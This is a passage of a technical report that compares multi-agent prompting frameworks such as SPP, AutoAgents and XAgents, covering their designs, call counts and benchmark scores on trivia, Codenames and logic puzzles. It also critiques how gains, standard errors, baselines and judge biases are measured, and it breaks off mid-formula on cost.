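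The Planner can assign several agents to one step to avoid this. In another example, a Zootopia Expert and a Historical Expert had to make sure together that five answers fitted into a story about the film *Zootopia*. The Zootopia Expert noted that earlier agents had already written the story, summarized the fictional city and repeated the story. The Historical Expert then repeated it with the same five answers. Each agent could have corrected the other, but neither changed an answer. All five answers seem to have been right, so the example does not show what the agents would have done with a wrong one.

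### How many calls AutoAgents makes

Chen and colleagues do not report how many calls a run takes, but their algorithm and prompts allow an estimate. The estimate below is for a four-step plan like the Lion King plan. It assumes that the Planner writes the first team and plan in one call, since a single prompt requests both. A full drafting round takes four calls, one for each observer and one for each revision, though no revision follows if an observer has no suggestions. The Action Observer makes one call per step, which selects the step and extracts the information for it. One agent carries out each step, its limit of five attempts includes the first, and tools make no model calls.

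| Part of the run | Fewest calls | Middle case | Most calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's first team and plan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Observers' feedback and revisions | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Action Observer, four steps | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Agents carrying out four steps | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 11 | 19 | 37 |

The fewest calls occur when neither observer has suggestions and every agent finishes in one call. The middle case has one full round of criticism and revision, a second round in which the observers have no suggestions, and two calls per step. The most calls occur when the system uses all three drafting rounds and all five attempts at every step. If two agents shared each step and took turns for five rounds, the maximum would be 57 calls.

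The middle case seems the most realistic for such methods, because the prompt requires an agent to finish by summarising its work in a "Final Output" action, which often takes a separate call. Nineteen calls would also be enough for a vote over 19 separately sampled chains of thought, although the calls would differ in length. Many AutoAgents calls have long prompts because they contain role descriptions and earlier results, and some of the output is repeated, such as the three copies of the Lion King story.

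### XAgents: rules that match questions to experts

XAgents (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) also has a planner, but the framework handles each subtask by asking experts from several fields the same question and combining their answers. The Planner Agent turns the task into a graph that starts from the original task, branches into simpler subtasks, and ends in a node that fuses their results. Arrows show which subtasks need the results of others.

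Within each subtask, a Domain Analyst Agent writes several rules of the form

IF the subtask belongs to domain k, THEN the answer comes from the expert for domain k

The domains, such as History or Entertainment-and-Media, come from a list of 20 that Yang and colleagues chose beforehand. For the IF part of each rule, the analyst labels how well the subtask fits the domain as High, Sub-High, Medium, Mid-Low, Lower or Low. The model assigns these labels by its own judgement, not by calculation. An Inference Expert Agent applies the rules, a Domain Expert Agent answers for each rule, and a Fusion Expert Agent combines the answers.

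When the experts disagree, XAgents first favours the answer with more votes, then the answer from the domain that better fits the question. In one published example, a trivia question about a film was a high fit for Entertainment-and-Media and a medium fit for Arts-and-Design and History. Two experts, including the one from the best-fitting domain, answered *Guess Who's Coming to Dinner* (1967). An expert from one of the medium-fit domains answered *The Lion in Winter* (1968). The fusion agent correctly kept the first film.

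In that example the votes and the labels supported the same answer. If votes take priority, two experts who agreed on a wrong film would outvote the best-fitting expert, even if that expert was right. The procedure resembles self-consistency, except that the answers differ because of the personas as well as random sampling. It also takes more computation per subtask. If each agent makes one call, the film question takes at least five calls: one for the analyst, three for the experts and one for the fusion.

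The 2024 version cannot change its graph once the planner has written it, so a badly chosen subtask stays in the plan. The revised *XAgents* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adds a Global Expert Agent that compares each subtask's result with the overall goal. If the fit is below Mid-Low, the system repeats the subtask with a note on what was missing. If that does not help, it removes the subtask as irrelevant or splits it into simpler ones. The system can therefore recover from a bad plan, but it still relies on the model to judge whether a result fits the goal.

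### Fixed, generated and searched teams

SPP, AutoAgents and XAgents generate their roles while they work on a task, whereas in other systems a person fixes the roles beforehand. One of these is *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), which uses two agents. A person provides an idea, such as building a trading bot, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. A separate agent makes the idea more specific. The trader then gives one instruction at a time, and the programmer carries it out, until the trader declares the task complete. In early trials, agents swapped roles or exchanged messages endlessly, which a single model would not do, so the prompts contain lines like "Never flip roles!"

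*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) models a software company with a Product Manager, an Architect, a Project Manager, an Engineer and a QA Engineer, who work in that order. They post documents and diagrams in set formats to a shared pool instead of chatting, and each role reads only what concerns it. The Engineer also writes and runs tests, and can retry up to three times to fix code that fails. These tests are the kind of outside check that made revision more dependable in single-model experiments. A system writing a trivia story has no similar test to run, unless it can search for the answers.

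Since 2024, researchers have also tried to have software find the best team. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, describe this as a search, which needs a space of possible designs, a method of exploring it and a way to score each design. A "meta agent" starts from an archive of known methods, such as chain-of-thought, Self-Refine and debate. It writes a new design as computer code, reviews it twice for novelty and tests it on validation questions. It then adds the design and its score to the archive and repeats the process. In a run of 25 iterations on visual puzzles, the third iteration produced a design that samples several chains of thought, refines them and combines the best answers, and many later designs built on it.

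*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) narrows the search by fixing the model and its temperature and providing ready-made building blocks called operators, including one that generates an answer, one that reviews and revises it, and one that takes a vote. It keeps every design it has tried in a tree, along with a record of which changes helped. To choose which design to modify next, it samples from the best few and the initial one, with 80% of the probability based on their scores and 20% spread evenly so that weaker designs still get a chance. The search produces one workflow for a whole class of questions. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that running AFlow for the recommended 20 rounds cost about $44.

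Using the same workflow for every question wastes model calls on easy ones. In *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore train a small network, the controller, to pick a team for each question. Their system, MaAS, builds the team in layers from operators such as chain-of-thought and debate, and the controller can stop early if the question looks easy. Training maximises the average of U − λC, where U measures how good the answer is, C is the cost of producing it, and λ sets how much cost matters.

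*MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to define the whole team at once, using one function to create agents and another to connect them. In the basic version of the training, the reward is 1 if the team's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The user can choose a low setting, which allows at most one sub-agent, or a high setting, which has no limit. *HierFlow* (2026) describes a two-level search in which each subtask gets its own small search, starting from a direct answer.

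What these systems leave to the designer varies a great deal:

| System | Who picks the roles or operators | When | What the designer or user must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | the user | before the task | an idea, two roles, prompts that keep the agents in role |
| MetaGPT | the designer | before any task | five roles, their order, document formats |
| SPP | the model, within its reply | for each task | one prompt with two demonstrations |
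| AutoAgents | the Planner | for each task | prompts for the four standing agents, tools, round limits |
| XAgents | the Domain Analyst | for each subtask | a list of domains, prompts, rules for disagreements |
| Automated Design of Agentic Systems | the meta agent | for each set of questions | starting designs, scored validation questions |
| AFlow | the search | for each set of questions | operators, a fixed model, scored validation questions |
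| MaAS | the trained controller | for each question | operators, scored training questions, the weight on cost |
| MAS-Orchestra | the trained orchestrator | for each question | types of sub-agent, training questions with answers, the low or high setting |

With automated design, the designer provides examples with known answers instead of writing roles. Someone who asks thousands of similar questions may have such examples, and can spread the computation for a search over all the questions. Someone with a single trivia question has no scored examples, and could use a searched or trained design only if another person had already produced one for similar questions. SPP, AutoAgents and XAgents need no such examples and can be applied to the question immediately, but there are then no scores to show whether a team suits it.

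## The framework authors' own tests on trivia, word games and logic puzzles

Wang, Mao and colleagues tested SPP on a trivia task, a word game and a set of logic puzzles. The developers of AutoAgents later reused the trivia task, and the developers of XAgents reused all three. With GPT-4, all three frameworks had higher average scores than standard prompting, chain-of-thought and Self-Refine. Later papers reproduced only some of these gains.

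### The three tasks

Trivia Creative Writing tests whether a model can recall several unrelated facts and fit them into one story. Wang, Mao and colleagues gave TriviaQA questions to a small open model with about three billion parameters and kept the ones it got wrong, so the questions are probably harder than those in TriviaQA as a whole. The benchmark has 100 tasks with five questions each and 100 with ten. GPT-4 suggested the story topics, which are nouns from popular culture.

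The Harry Potter task that asks for Balfour's successor (Henry Campbell-Bannerman) has four other questions. They ask for the man behind the Chipmunks (David Seville), the Lloyd Webber musical that opened in the US in December 1993 (*Sunset Boulevard*), the act that had a 1970s number one with "Kiss You All Over" (Exile), and the cause of the singer Kathleen Ferrier's death (cancer). A program searches the story for each answer, or any variant that TriviaQA accepts, and the score is the share of questions with a match.

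The program does not score the quality of the writing, because Wang, Mao and colleagues found that even people struggled to say which method produced better stories. It also does not check how the story uses an answer. A story would still get the point if it called Campbell-Bannerman the prime minister *before* Balfour, or if it named three possible successors including the right one.

Codenames Collaborative adapts a board game from BIG-Bench, the larger collection behind BIG-Bench Hard. One player, the Spymaster, sees a list of words, knows which are targets, and gives a one-word hint. The other, the Guesser, sees the list and the hint and tries to pick out the targets. The same model plays both parts in turn, and the score is the share of targets it finds. The test has 50 games.

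In one game with a list of 19 words, the targets were "kick" and "rope". With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 gave the hint "sport", then as the Guesser chose "gear" and "kick", scoring 1 out of 2. With SPP, a Word Association Expert suggested thinking of activities that involve both kicking and a rope, and the leader gave the hint "jump". As the Guesser, the model consulted a Linguist and an Athlete and chose both targets. A human partner might not have connected "jump" with "kick". The test is easier to automate than a game with people, but it measures a narrower skill, which is how well the model understands its own hints.

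The Logic Grid Puzzle task has 200 puzzles from BIG-Bench, similar to the one about Ana, Ben and Cora. The score is the share of correct house numbers. Since the puzzles typically have two to five houses, a random guess would be right 20% to 50% of the time.

### Scores with GPT-4

Wang, Mao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and ran each method with and without a system message, a standing instruction that precedes the user's prompt. The message told the model that it was an AI assistant that helps people find information. They reported the average of the runs with and without it. The Self-Refine scores below are for answers after one revision.

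| Method | Trivia, 5 questions (%) | Trivia, 10 questions (%) | Codenames (%) | Logic puzzles (%) | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 57.7 | Wang, Mao and colleagues |
| Chain-of-thought | 67.1 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 65.8 | Wang, Mao and colleagues |
| Self-Refine | 73.9 | 76.9 | 64.6 | 60.0 | Wang, Mao and colleagues |
| SPP | 79.9 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 68.3 | Wang, Mao and colleagues |
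| AutoAgents | 82.0 | 85.3 | 81.4 | 71.8 | trivia: Chen and colleagues; the rest: Yang and colleagues |
| XAgents | 84.4 | 88.1 | 83.5 | 75.0 | Yang and colleagues |

The five-question trivia tasks contain 500 questions in all. Standard prompting included about 373 of the answers in its stories, SPP about 400, AutoAgents 410 and XAgents 422.

AutoAgents' scores on Codenames and the logic puzzles come from the developers of XAgents, a competing framework. For the earlier methods, both later papers print the same scores as Wang, Mao and colleagues, to the decimal, so their authors seem to have copied the scores instead of running the methods again. Yang and colleagues give Self-Refine 75.3% on Codenames, which was its score before any revision, so their table doesn't show how much revision lowered it.

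### Chain-of-thought, revision and personas

Chain-of-thought lowered the trivia scores by 7.5 and 8.5 points and raised the logic score by 8.1 points. Wang, Mao and colleagues concluded that it draws out a model's reasoning ability but not its knowledge. This agrees with the surveys of chain-of-thought, which found large gains on calculation and small ones on recall, though not a loss of seven or eight points on knowledge questions.

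The chain-of-thought prompt may be partly responsible for these scores. For the trivia tasks, it was "Make a plan then write", followed by a format for the plan and the story. GPT-4 wrote reasonable plans and then got facts wrong in the story. A story plan doesn't require the model to settle the answers first, whereas SPP's brainstorming stage encourages this and the AutoAgents plan for the Lion King story required it. A single model told to answer the questions and then write the story would have been a stronger baseline. Without that baseline, the scores don't distinguish the benefit of personas from the benefit of answering before writing.

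One revision with Self-Refine barely changed the five-question trivia score (73.8% before and 73.9% after) and raised the logic score from 58.8% to 60.0%, but it lowered the Codenames score by more than ten points. Wang, Mao and colleagues observed that the model tended to change its first response even when it was already good. Their prompts may have encouraged this. The feedback prompt for logic puzzles asked for criticism only if the answer was wrong, but the one for Codenames always asked for a critique to improve the answer. A new Codenames hint also changes the whole game, while a rewritten trivia story can keep the names that were already correct.

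Solo Performance Prompting (SPP) beat standard prompting by 5.3 and 7.7 points on the two trivia tasks, 3.6 on Codenames and 10.6 on logic puzzles. On the trivia tasks, GPT-4 created varied and specific personas. On the logic puzzles, it usually created much the same personas each time, often a "Logic Puzzle Expert", though the puzzles never mention that term. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting came within 2.5 points of SPP on the logic puzzles, or five puzzles out of 200, so most of the gain there did not require personas.

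The averages also hide differences between the two settings. On the logic puzzles, chain-of-thought scored higher than SPP with the system message (69.5% to 66.3%) but lower without it (62.1% to 70.4%). On Codenames without the system message, SPP scored 75.5%, slightly below standard prompting's 76.3%. Trivia was the only task on which SPP scored highest of these four methods in both settings.

Chen and colleagues attribute AutoAgents' trivia gain to the discussions that produce the team and to the two kinds of refinement during execution. AutoAgents led SPP by 2.1 points with five questions and 0.6 with ten, which is small for a system that probably makes well over ten model calls per story.

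Yang and colleagues credit XAgents' result on the logic puzzles to the reasoning built into its IF-THEN rules. But those rules decide which field's expert should answer, and a puzzle about houses and instruments does not require expertise in any field. The planner's division of the puzzle into subtasks, or the merging of several answers to each subtask, seems a more likely cause. Yang and colleagues also report that XAgents outperformed the other methods with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B.

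### Single questions and weaker models

Before settling on five and ten questions, Wang, Mao and colleagues varied the number of questions per story. With a single question, all the prompting methods scored similarly. SPP was clearly better only when the story needed several answers, and the order of the questions made little difference. They attribute this to personas helping when a task requires knowledge from many fields at once. SPP would therefore have helped little or not at all with a single trivia question, even with GPT-4.

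The reason is not entirely clear. Standard prompting scored slightly higher with ten questions (77.0%) than with five (74.6%), so adding questions did not steadily make each fact harder to recall.

SPP also failed to improve scores with GPT-3.5 and Llama2-13b-chat. Llama 2 often listed the participants and then stopped, even when told to simulate the dialogue. Wang, Mao and colleagues compared these failures to child development, since children don't begin pretend play until they are about two or three. A simpler explanation for Llama 2 is that it could not follow a long prompt with two worked demonstrations, an ability they also say the method requires.

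Yuan, Song and colleagues (2025) reran the three tasks in *EvoAgent* with several frameworks, including their own. EvoAgent starts with one agent and its answer. In each round, the model modifies the earlier agent to create a new specialised one, and checks that the new agent is suitable and different enough. The new agent then answers the question, and the model merges its answer with the previous result. They used three rounds, and gave Self-Refine three iterations to match.

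| Method | GPT-4 trivia (%) | GPT-4 Codenames (%) | GPT-4 logic (%) | GPT-3.5 trivia (%) | GPT-3.5 Codenames (%) | GPT-3.5 logic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 75.4 | 79.4 | 60.5 | 56.2 | 76.3 | 48.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | 74.0 | 80.4 | 65.5 | 51.0 | 71.1 | 47.5 |
| Self-Refine | 74.6 | 79.4 | 64.5 | 59.2 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| SPP | 79.2 | 78.4 | 64.5 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 56.0 |
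| AutoAgents | 82.0 | 83.6 | 69.0 | 55.4 | 52.2 | 68.0 |
| EvoAgent | 84.4 | 84.5 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

With GPT-4, SPP still beat standard prompting on trivia, by 3.8 points, but its advantage on Codenames did not persist, and it scored a point below chain-of-thought on the logic puzzles. Chain-of-thought lowered trivia scores by 1.4 points, down from 7.5.

The GPT-3.5 results are more mixed than Wang, Mao and colleagues' account suggests. SPP raised the logic score by 8 points but lowered the Codenames score by more than 14. AutoAgents raised the logic score by 20 points and lowered the Codenames score by 24, so a framework's success on one task is a poor guide to its effect on another. Llama2-13b-chat again did very badly with SPP, scoring 4% on trivia, compared with 28% with standard prompting and 46% with chain-of-thought.

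### AutoAgents on open-ended questions

Chen and colleagues also compared AutoAgents with single models on the 80 questions of MT-bench, which cover areas such as common sense, counterfactuals and coding. These questions have no fixed answer, so the test measured evaluators' preferences. One evaluator was FairEval, a language-model judge with several corrections for known biases. The others were volunteers, who rated the responses for helpfulness, reliability, accuracy and level of detail.

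The automatic judge preferred AutoAgents to GPT-4 on 61 of the 80 questions (76.3%), and the volunteers preferred it on 50 (62.5%). AutoAgents also beat ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, on 96.3% of the questions according to the judge and 75% according to the volunteers. But AutoAgents ran on GPT-4, so those wins partly reflect the difference between the models. The comparison with GPT-4 is the useful one for someone deciding whether to build a team of agents around a model they already have.

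The volunteers favoured AutoAgents less strongly than the automatic judge did in every comparison. Chen and colleagues attribute the preference for AutoAgents to its fuller answers and more elaborate explanations, and level of detail was one of the volunteers' criteria. A system that makes many calls has an advantage on that criterion, whether or not its answers are more accurate. Similarly, Madaan and colleagues found that Self-Refine did well in votes on conversation but hardly improved maths results.

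### Later tests on the same tasks

Developers of newer frameworks continued to use the trivia task. *ACT* (Nakatsuji, Tateishi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each agent takes one part of the task and the agents hold meetings to agree on what the whole task requires. Between meetings, each agent can create an expert and ask it about anything the agent still needs to know. With five agents, ACT scored 82.0% on trivia, the same as AutoAgents. The paper's baseline scores for chain-of-thought, Self-Refine and SPP are identical to the 2023 figures.

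Nakatsuji and colleagues also extended the task to questions without a single right answer. They took questions and replies about subjects such as tea and architecture from Reddit, and had four agents combine their solutions in one business proposal. Five human experts gave each proposal up to one point per agent's task, depending on how well it matched the Reddit replies. ACT averaged 2.85 out of 4, CAMEL 2.26 and SPP 1.91. The experts scored SPP below CAMEL, a much simpler pair of agents, but an automatic judge ranked SPP higher.

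Zhang, Liu and Xiao (2025) offer a more informative comparison in *MetaAgent* because they ran both the trivia task and a very different test, GPQA Diamond, using GPT-4o throughout. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. MetaAgent designs one team for a whole type of task. The team works as a finite state machine, a set of stages with rules for moving between them. Each stage has an agent, an instruction and a verifier. Depending on the agent's output, the verifier moves to another stage, returns to an earlier one or has the agent try again.

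| Method | Trivia (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 76 | 46 |
| Chain-of-thought | 74 | 44 |
| Self-consistency | 74 | 49 |
| Multi-agent debate | 73 | 54 |
| Self-Refine | 76 | 55 |
| SPP | 79 | 45 |
| MetaAgent | 86 | 60 |
| MetaAgent without tools | 79 | 52 |

SPP beat Self-Refine by three points on trivia but scored ten points lower on GPQA, a difference of about 20 questions. It did no better on GPQA than a direct answer. Debate had the lowest trivia score but gained eight points on GPQA. This may be because Self-Refine and debate give the model more than one full attempt at a difficult problem, while SPP's characters share a single reply. On trivia, where the model has to recall a name, more attempts from the same memory may not help much.

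MetaAgent had the highest scores on both tests, but it could use a search engine and run code, while the other methods relied on the model alone. When Zhang, Liu and Xiao removed these tools, MetaAgent's trivia score fell to the level of SPP, and its GPQA score fell below those of Self-Refine and debate. They also tested MetaAgent without its usual step of merging stages whose agents have similar roles. This version scored 65% on trivia, 11 points below a direct answer from one model, and its failures often involved very long text from unnecessary stages.

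Of the three tasks, Codenames has most clearly been reused in 2026, in altered forms. Stav and colleagues used it to test self-correction, with a board of six words (three targets and three decoys). The Guesser chooses how many words to pick, gaining a point for each target and losing one for each decoy, so a vague hint lowers the score more than it did in the 2023 version. *CuriousTogether* (2026), a study of curiosity in groups of agents, uses 90 of the BIG-Bench examples as one of its tests.

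The strongest models now answer trivia questions more accurately. GPT-5.2 scores over 90% on TriviaQA, which leaves little room for any framework to improve, although Wang, Mao and colleagues had selected harder questions from that dataset. Giving a model a role also seems to have little effect on its answer to a single trivia question. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports TriviaQA results for GPT-4.1-mini in the roles of mathematician, physicist, physician and scientist, with the role placed before the question, after it or split around it. Accuracy ranged from 82.5% to 84.5%, highest for the mathematician and lowest for the physician. These roles were the same for every question, so the results do not rule out a larger effect from a role that fits the question, such as a historian for the one about Balfour.

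## How a gain over standard prompting is measured

Papers on multi-agent frameworks usually list each method's percentage change from standard prompting beside its score. Chen and colleagues list +9.9% for AutoAgents on the five-question trivia stories, and Yang and colleagues list +24.4% for AutoAgents on the logic puzzles. These percentages are relative to the standard-prompting score, so they are not the number of additional questions AutoAgents got right out of every hundred.

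### Relative gains and percentage points

Both figures are relative gains:

relative gain = (new score − standard score) / standard score

On trivia, the relative gain is (82.0 − 74.6) / 74.6 = 0.099, or 9.9%. The difference between the scores is 7.4 percentage points, or 37 more correct answers out of 500. On the logic puzzles, the relative gain is (71.8 − 57.7) / 57.7 = 0.244, or 24.4%, and the difference is 14.1 points.

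An increase of the same number of points is a larger relative gain when the standard score is low. A rise from 50% to 60% is a relative gain of 20%, while a rise from 80% to 90% is a relative gain of 12.5%. This explains part of the contrast between the two AutoAgents figures. The two results are much closer when measured by mistakes avoided. The share of missed answers fell by 29% on trivia, from 25.4% to 18.0%, and by 33% on the logic puzzles, from 42.3% to 28.2%.

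Authors sometimes report absolute and relative gains together. Yang and colleagues write in one sentence that XAgents' five-question trivia score is 2.4 points above AutoAgents' and 10.7% above standard prompting's. The 10.7% is a mistake. Their table gives a relative gain of 13.1%, which matches the scores, and 10.7% is XAgents' gain on Codenames.

### Sampling error

Another 200 logic puzzles of the same kind would have produced somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger pool that nobody sees. The standard error estimates how far a score typically lies from the score on the whole pool. For questions that are either right or wrong, with a share s right out of n,

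standard error = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

For AutoAgents and standard prompting on the logic puzzles, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Standard prompting: √(0.577 × 0.423 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points.
2. AutoAgents: √(0.718 × 0.282 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points.
3. The difference between the two scores: √(3.5² + 3.2²) = 4.7 points.
4. The gain in standard errors: 14.1 / 4.7 = 3.0.

By convention, researchers treat a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance. The gain is well above that threshold, but its size is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors on each side) runs from about 5 to 23 points. The evidence that AutoAgents outperforms SPP is much weaker. Its lead is 3.5 points, less than the standard error of 4.6, and the 95% interval runs from 5.5 points behind SPP to 12.5 points ahead.

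Codenames has only 50 games, so the formula gives an error of up to about 8 points for the difference between two methods. The true error is probably smaller, because a player can find some of the targets and partial scores vary less than all-or-nothing ones. SPP gained 3.6 points on Codenames and AutoAgents gained 6.0, both below that upper limit.

Miller also calculates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 1,000 questions, even when the model's answers have no randomness. With 198 questions and one randomly sampled answer to each, the smallest difference a test would detect that reliably is 13.2 points. Ten answers per question would reduce this to 7.5. The logic test has 200 puzzles, so it was large enough to detect a gain like AutoAgents' 14.1 points but far too small to detect a lead of 3.5, which would take roughly 2,800 puzzles on the same assumptions.

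### Shared puzzles and shared stories

The calculation above treats the two scores as if each method had its own set of puzzles. In fact both methods faced the same 200, and a puzzle that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired analysis takes the difference on each puzzle, so that the shared difficulty cancels out:

error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the two methods' results across puzzles. If r were 0.5, the standard error of AutoAgents' gain over standard prompting would fall from 4.7 to 3.3 points, and the gain would be more than four standard errors. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired error is usually close to the error of a single score, so the paired error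 here would be about 3.2 to 3.5 points.

A paired comparison could show that even AutoAgents' seven-puzzle lead over SPP is unlikely to be chance. Suppose AutoAgents alone solved 10 puzzles, SPP alone solved 3, and the two had the same result on all the others. The lead would be about two standard errors, but only about one if the counts were 27 and 20. The published tables give only totals, so readers cannot tell which case applies. The scores may also not cover exactly the same puzzles, since Wang, Mao and colleagues dropped the rare replies that triggered the provider's content filter.

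The error is larger for the trivia stories because answers within a story are not independent. The 500 questions come in 100 groups of five, and the model answers each group in a single story. When Llama 2 listed its participants and then stopped, it lost all five answers at once. The 500 answers therefore carry less information than answers to 500 separate questions would.

If the five answers in a story were independent, the standard error of AutoAgents' 7.4-point gain would be 2.6 points before pairing. If they were always all right or all wrong, the test would in effect have 100 questions, and the standard error would be 5.8 points. With a mild correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same story, the standard error would be 3.1 points, and the gain would be 2.4 times that.

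Grouping had a larger effect in some of Miller's examples. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the standard error that accounts for grouping was three times the simple one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that even the corrected error is too small when there are few groups, which is a bigger problem for a benchmark drawn from a handful of sources than for one with 100 stories.

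### Repeated runs

Wang, Mao and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which should make a model pick the most likely token every time, but GPT-4's output still varied. They ran the five-question trivia test three times with each of three methods. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation, which measures the spread between runs.

| Method | Run 1 (%) | Run 2 (%) | Run 3 (%) | Mean ± standard deviation |
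|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 75.6 | 74.4 | 73.1 | 74.4 ± 1.3 |
| Chain-of-thought | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 69.7 ± 1.0 |
| SPP | 80.0 | 79.8 | 80.8 | 80.2 ± 0.5 |

SPP's worst run beat standard prompting's best by 4.2 points, so its advantage on these stories did not come from a lucky run. But all the runs used the same questions, so the small spread between runs doesn't measure how the methods would do on other questions. Sida Wang illustrates this with two models that each answer 100 true-or-false questions the same way every time, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Their scores would not vary between runs, but the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of 5, so the second model is not reliably better.

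Setting the temperature to 0 also improves precision less than it seems to, because it makes the score depend more on which questions the test includes. A question that the model would get right 60% of the time becomes a certain success, and one that it would get right 40% of the time becomes a certain failure. In an example by Miller, with true-or-false questions of evenly spread difficulty, the variance from the choice of questions triples. With one answer per question, this increase exactly cancels the reduction in variance from removing randomness in the answers. Miller advises keeping the model's normal temperature and averaging several answers per question.

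Small changes to the prompt can affect a score more than rerunning the same prompt. Switching the system message on or off changed chain-of-thought's score on the logic puzzles by 7.4 points. With each method at its better setting, SPP led chain-of-thought on these puzzles by only 0.9 points, compared with 2.5 when the two settings were averaged. Picking the better setting after seeing the scores favours lucky results, though for both methods.

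According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, most evaluations still lack error bars, even though a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

### Where the baseline scores came from

A gain can also be large because the baseline is weak or out of date. Chen and colleagues ran AutoAgents on a June 2023 version of GPT-4. They seem to have copied the baseline scores from Wang, Mao and colleagues, who had used GPT-4 through a March 2023 version of Microsoft's interface. Some of the 7.4-point trivia gain could therefore come from a change in the model.

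When Yuan and colleagues reran the logic puzzles, standard prompting scored 2.8 points higher than in the earlier table, and AutoAgents scored 2.8 points lower. This cut the gain from 14.1 points to 8.5, and the relative gain from 24.4% to 14.0%. If the two methods' results are not paired by puzzle, the 8.5-point gain is 1.8 standard errors.

Copying scores can also attach them to the wrong method. Yang and colleagues listed Self-Refine's Codenames score as 75.3%, its score before any revision, instead of 64.6%. Their table therefore shows Self-Refine losing 0.1% against standard prompting, while the original table shows a loss of 14.6%. This error made the baseline stronger, so it did not make XAgents look better.

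### What the baseline prompts asked for

SPP's prompt includes two worked conversations, while the standard prompt only states the task. Wang, Mao and colleagues call SPP zero-shot, meaning that the prompt has no examples of the task, because neither conversation comes from the test tasks. But the conversations show the model how to draft, check and revise. A closer control would be a prompt with the same two problems solved by one careful writer instead of a cast of experts. These examples might raise the standard score, but they might also lower it, since worked examples reduced the accuracy of some newer models that Pushkin and colleagues tested.

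The original chain-of-thought prompt for trivia asked for a plan of the story rather than reasoning about the questions. When Yuan and colleagues used a more general instruction, "You need to give reasons first and then give the answer", chain-of-thought scored 74.0% instead of 67.1%. SPP's lead over chain-of-thought was 5.2 points in their results, compared with 12.8 in the original table. The versions of GPT-4 also differed, so the wording may not account for the whole change.

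Prompt wording seems to matter for Self-Refine too. In their rewriting prompt, Yuan and colleagues warn the model that the suggestions may be wrong and tell it to decide critically whether to accept them. With that prompt, GPT-4 scored 79.4% on Codenames after three iterations, the same as its direct score. In the original test, its score had dropped by more than ten points after one revision. GPT-3.5's score still fell by about 30 points with the new prompt.

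### What the scoring rewards

String matching, in which a program searches the trivia stories for accepted answers, detects only missing answers, although Wang, Mao and colleagues present it as a way to detect invented facts. A story loses one point whether it leaves out the cause of Kathleen Ferrier's death or gives the wrong cause, and a story with all five answers right loses no points for inventing ten other facts. A correct answer also scores zero if its spelling is not on the list of variants.

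This kind of scoring can favour longer texts, which have more room to mention an answer. If a method writes out a discussion before the final story, the program has to search only the story. Otherwise the method could gain a point for an answer that an expert mentioned but the leader never used.

Answers to open-ended questions need a judge, and language-model judges tend to rate longer answers higher. Chen and colleagues publish an example in which the question is how vaccinations protect people and what herd immunity is. GPT-4's answer has about 275 words, and the answer from AutoAgents' team of an Immunology Expert, a Public Health Expert and a Language Expert has about 425. Much of the extra text repeats how the immune system remembers an infection. Length could explain why the automatic judge favoured AutoAgents more strongly than the volunteers did, but the published results do not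 separate the effect of length from that of quality.

The volunteers' 62.5% preference for AutoAgents over GPT-4 is about 2.3 standard errors above an even split, so it is probably real. The precision of the automatic judge's 76.3% is harder to estimate because the verdicts depend on which model judges and how the prompt is worded. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Adding questions does not solve this problem, since every new question goes through the same judge and the same prompt.

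Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, so that the model recalls an answer instead of working it out. TriviaQA (2017) and BIG-Bench (2022) were both public before GPT-4's release. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI mixed GSM8K's training problems, but not its test problems, into GPT-4's training data. It recommends treating the GSM8K score as between a true test of transfer and the result of tuning for that benchmark.

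An indirect check for leakage is to name the dataset in the prompt and see whether the score rises. *Notes on Applicability of GPT-4 to Document Understanding* (2024) reports increases of up to 3.8 points on questions about documents, which may be a sign of leakage, though the evidence is inconclusive. When two methods are compared on the same model, leakage raises both scores, so much of its effect cancels out. It can still distort the gain, because memorised questions leave less room for improvement and one prompt may be better than another at getting the model to recall memorised answers.

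### Accuracy beside cost

The gain column also leaves out what the gain cost. A simple measure is

points per extra call = (new score − baseline score) / (new calls − baseline calls)

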